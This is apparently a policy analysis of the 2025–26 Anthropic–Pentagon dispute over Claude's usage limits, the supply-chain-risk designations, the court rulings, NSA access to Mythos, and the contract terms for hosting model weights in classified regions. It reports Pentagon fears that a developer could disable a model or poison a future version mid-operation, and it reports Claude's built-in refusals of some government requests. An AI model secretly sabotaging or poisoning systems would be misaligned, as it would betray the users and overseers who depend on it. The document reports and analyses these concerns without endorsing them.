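The Pentagon had accepted limits on Claude for about two years. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the government gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

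Eighteen months is longer than the 6–12 months estimated earlier for clearing a company. If another developer also needed that long, renting spare capacity would take 26–42 months, compared with 30–48 for a purpose-built centre, and more than half of the expected time saving would disappear. A Secret clearance might be faster, and Anthropic has already been through the process.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

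Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon argued that it needed Claude for every lawful purpose and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and exclude it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that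 Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the companies whose classified-network agreements the Pentagon announced in May all accepted its terms of "any lawful use". The dispute was therefore about contract terms, which would have mattered whether Claude was on a classified network or an ordinary one.

### The supply-chain designations

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

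That ban could have affected far more than classified work. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the military, and Anthropic runs Claude on chips from both companies. If they had obeyed the ban, Anthropic could have lost much of the computing power that runs its commercial service. The government later conceded that no law authorized this part of Hegseth's announcement.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One, Section 3252 of the US military code, lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The other is a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts.

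The Pentagon justified the Section 3252 designation with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its technology chief, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations and had become hostile in the press. Two days later, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

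### Two courts, two answers

In March, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in the California case. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to pause the designation under the 2018 law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order. According to MeriTalk, the judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts from managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

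At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify designating the company a supply chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had also asked the Pentagon to reconsider, but the Pentagon refused in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

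Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had dropped its argument that the company could interfere with a model already running on government systems, and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin found no evidence that the company would do so, and held that Section 3252 covers hidden sabotage rather than open disagreement over a contract. Lin also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public statements.

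The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found ample support for the Pentagon's decision. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's political views.

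Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Judge Lin found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on Pentagon systems, while the appeals court relied on restrictions inside Claude. These can both be true, because a model trained to refuse some requests will keep refusing them after delivery, but Anthropic can't step in later to stop a use it dislikes. The company's influence over a model that an agency runs therefore comes almost entirely from training and contract terms.

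On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision leaves US firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected in November that the court would agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

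The designation under the 2018 law bars the military and contractors working for it from using Claude. Government lawyers said in the California case that the Section 3252 designation was narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. Contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

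### Mythos at the NSA and the June access order

The NSA was still using Mythos with the White House's permission. In May the government and Anthropic were finalizing a classified contract that left out the phrase "any lawful use" and barred the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. White House officials wanted other companies to adopt similar terms.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the NSA and CIA could accept a condition from Anthropic that the Pentagon would not, because the two agencies are already prohibited from gathering intelligence inside the United States, so the condition changed little for them. A developer's ability to negotiate may therefore depend heavily on which agency it deals with.

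In June, US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company suspended both (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). The export-control order concerned who could use the models, so the government could presumably have issued it even if Anthropic had kept every copy in its own data centres. Staying out of classified regions would therefore not protect a developer from this kind of control.

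By 24 June, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the loss to White House restrictions. The agency's contract was classified, so the loss probably affected at least some classified work. Support from one powerful agency may not protect a developer for long if the White House can overrule that agency.

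In late August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models. The official did not say which companies were taking part.

A developer can let government testers send prompts to a model on its own servers without giving them the weights. But a developer whose best model was already in a classified region might find it harder to refuse closer access. The government would have cleared staff and approved systems nearby, so the developer could no longer object that it had no safe way to provide that access.

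### The Pentagon's move to other models

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is the event that most directly concerns classified hosting. Vincent reported in September that the department expected to finish the replacement by the end of that month. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer can change from month to month. He also said military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

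The military kept using Claude for months after calling Anthropic a security risk. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but it could not have switched the model off. This undermines the fear that a developer could suddenly disable a model in a classified region. It also means a developer has no technical way to make an agency stop using its model after a dispute.

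The events differ in how much they reveal about classified hosting:

| Event | What it concerned |
|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" terms | Contracts for both classified and unclassified work |
| Supply-chain designations | The right to sell to the government, especially for national security systems |
| Foreign-access order | Who could use the models, wherever the weights were |
| The NSA's loss of Mythos 5 | Government use of a model, probably including classified systems |
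| NSA interest in all models | Access and voluntary testing, with no stated need to hold weights |
| Pentagon's move off Claude | Models running on classified networks |

### What the dispute would have meant for a tenant

Suppose Anthropic had been doing its most sensitive research in a classified region when the dispute began. Its access would have depended on a government contract, probably with the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. Trump's order to all federal agencies would have threatened that contract, even though the research had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons.

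Looking for a sponsor outside the Pentagon might not have helped. The National Nuclear Security Administration's new classified cloud is another possible route for a developer, but the agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's technology and issued stop-work orders to the company.

A court could have given Anthropic some protection. Lin's March ruling restored the situation before the government's measures, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or bar it from lawfully switching suppliers. A tenant might win a lawsuit over illegal punishment and still lose its space if the agency had a lawful reason to end the contract.

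If an agency ended a developer's contract, the developer would have to move its research elsewhere, perhaps within six months. A new secure data centre takes years to build, so the developer would probably have to return to commercial servers, and the weights would lose their extra protection just when relations with the government were at their worst. A developer in its own data centre would still face export controls and the Defense Production Act, but an agency could not evict it by ending a contract.

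This is a serious drawback of renting, especially for a developer that expects to disagree with the government. A company willing to accept "any lawful use" might see little risk, but a new administration could impose different terms, so the company would have to trust every future government as well as the current one.

### Contract terms that could protect a developer

A carefully written contract could reduce some of these risks. Of the protections below, only limits on use clearly appeared in an agreement covering classified work.

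| Term | What it could do | What exists in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Prohibit particular uses | Anthropic's Pentagon terms had them, and its planned NSA contract included one |
| Keys held by the developer | Let the developer keep the weights unreadable without its consent | The technology exists, but Anthropic had no such control over Claude on Pentagon systems |
| Cleared developer staff on site | Let the developer see problems and help fix them | Anthropic has a facility clearance, but the court record gives it only a supporting role |
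| Exit rights | Require deletion or return of the weights and allow time to move | The government set a six-month phase-out, and no right to demand deletion is publicly known |
| Audits of use | Check whether an agency follows the contract | Claude Gov records risk scores, but Anthropic can't see them |

Developer-held keys would be hard to include when an agency runs the model, because a developer could stop the model from restarting by withholding the key. This would give the developer the power to cut off a military system, which the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. Michael had already objected to a suggestion that officials call Anthropic in real time when they needed an exception to its limits.

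The same keys would be much easier to justify for a tenant. If the model does only the developer's research, withholding a key would not interrupt any government operation. The developer could also use the key to make its weights unreadable if it lost access to the region. Because of the gaps in current chips, the keys would not fully protect the weights from the operator.

Cleared staff would help a developer notice faults that government users miss. But these staff might be unable to tell uncleared colleagues what they saw, so the contract would need to let them report technical problems without revealing secrets.

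An audit could work in a similar way. An inspector with the right clearance could compare an agency's records with the contract, then tell the developer whether there had been violations and how serious they were. The inspector might use Claude Gov's risk scores to choose which records to examine. The contract would also need to specify which records the agency must keep and for how long, because if the system erased prompts after each session, there might be too little left to check.

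For a developer renting capacity in a classified region, the most important contract term would be the right to leave. The contract could guarantee a notice period, an official review of the weights by a fixed date, and access to the accelerators until the move was complete. It should also let the developer keep an encrypted backup outside the region. That backup would give spies another copy to steal, so the developer would need to store the decryption key separately and never decrypt the weights on an ordinary server.
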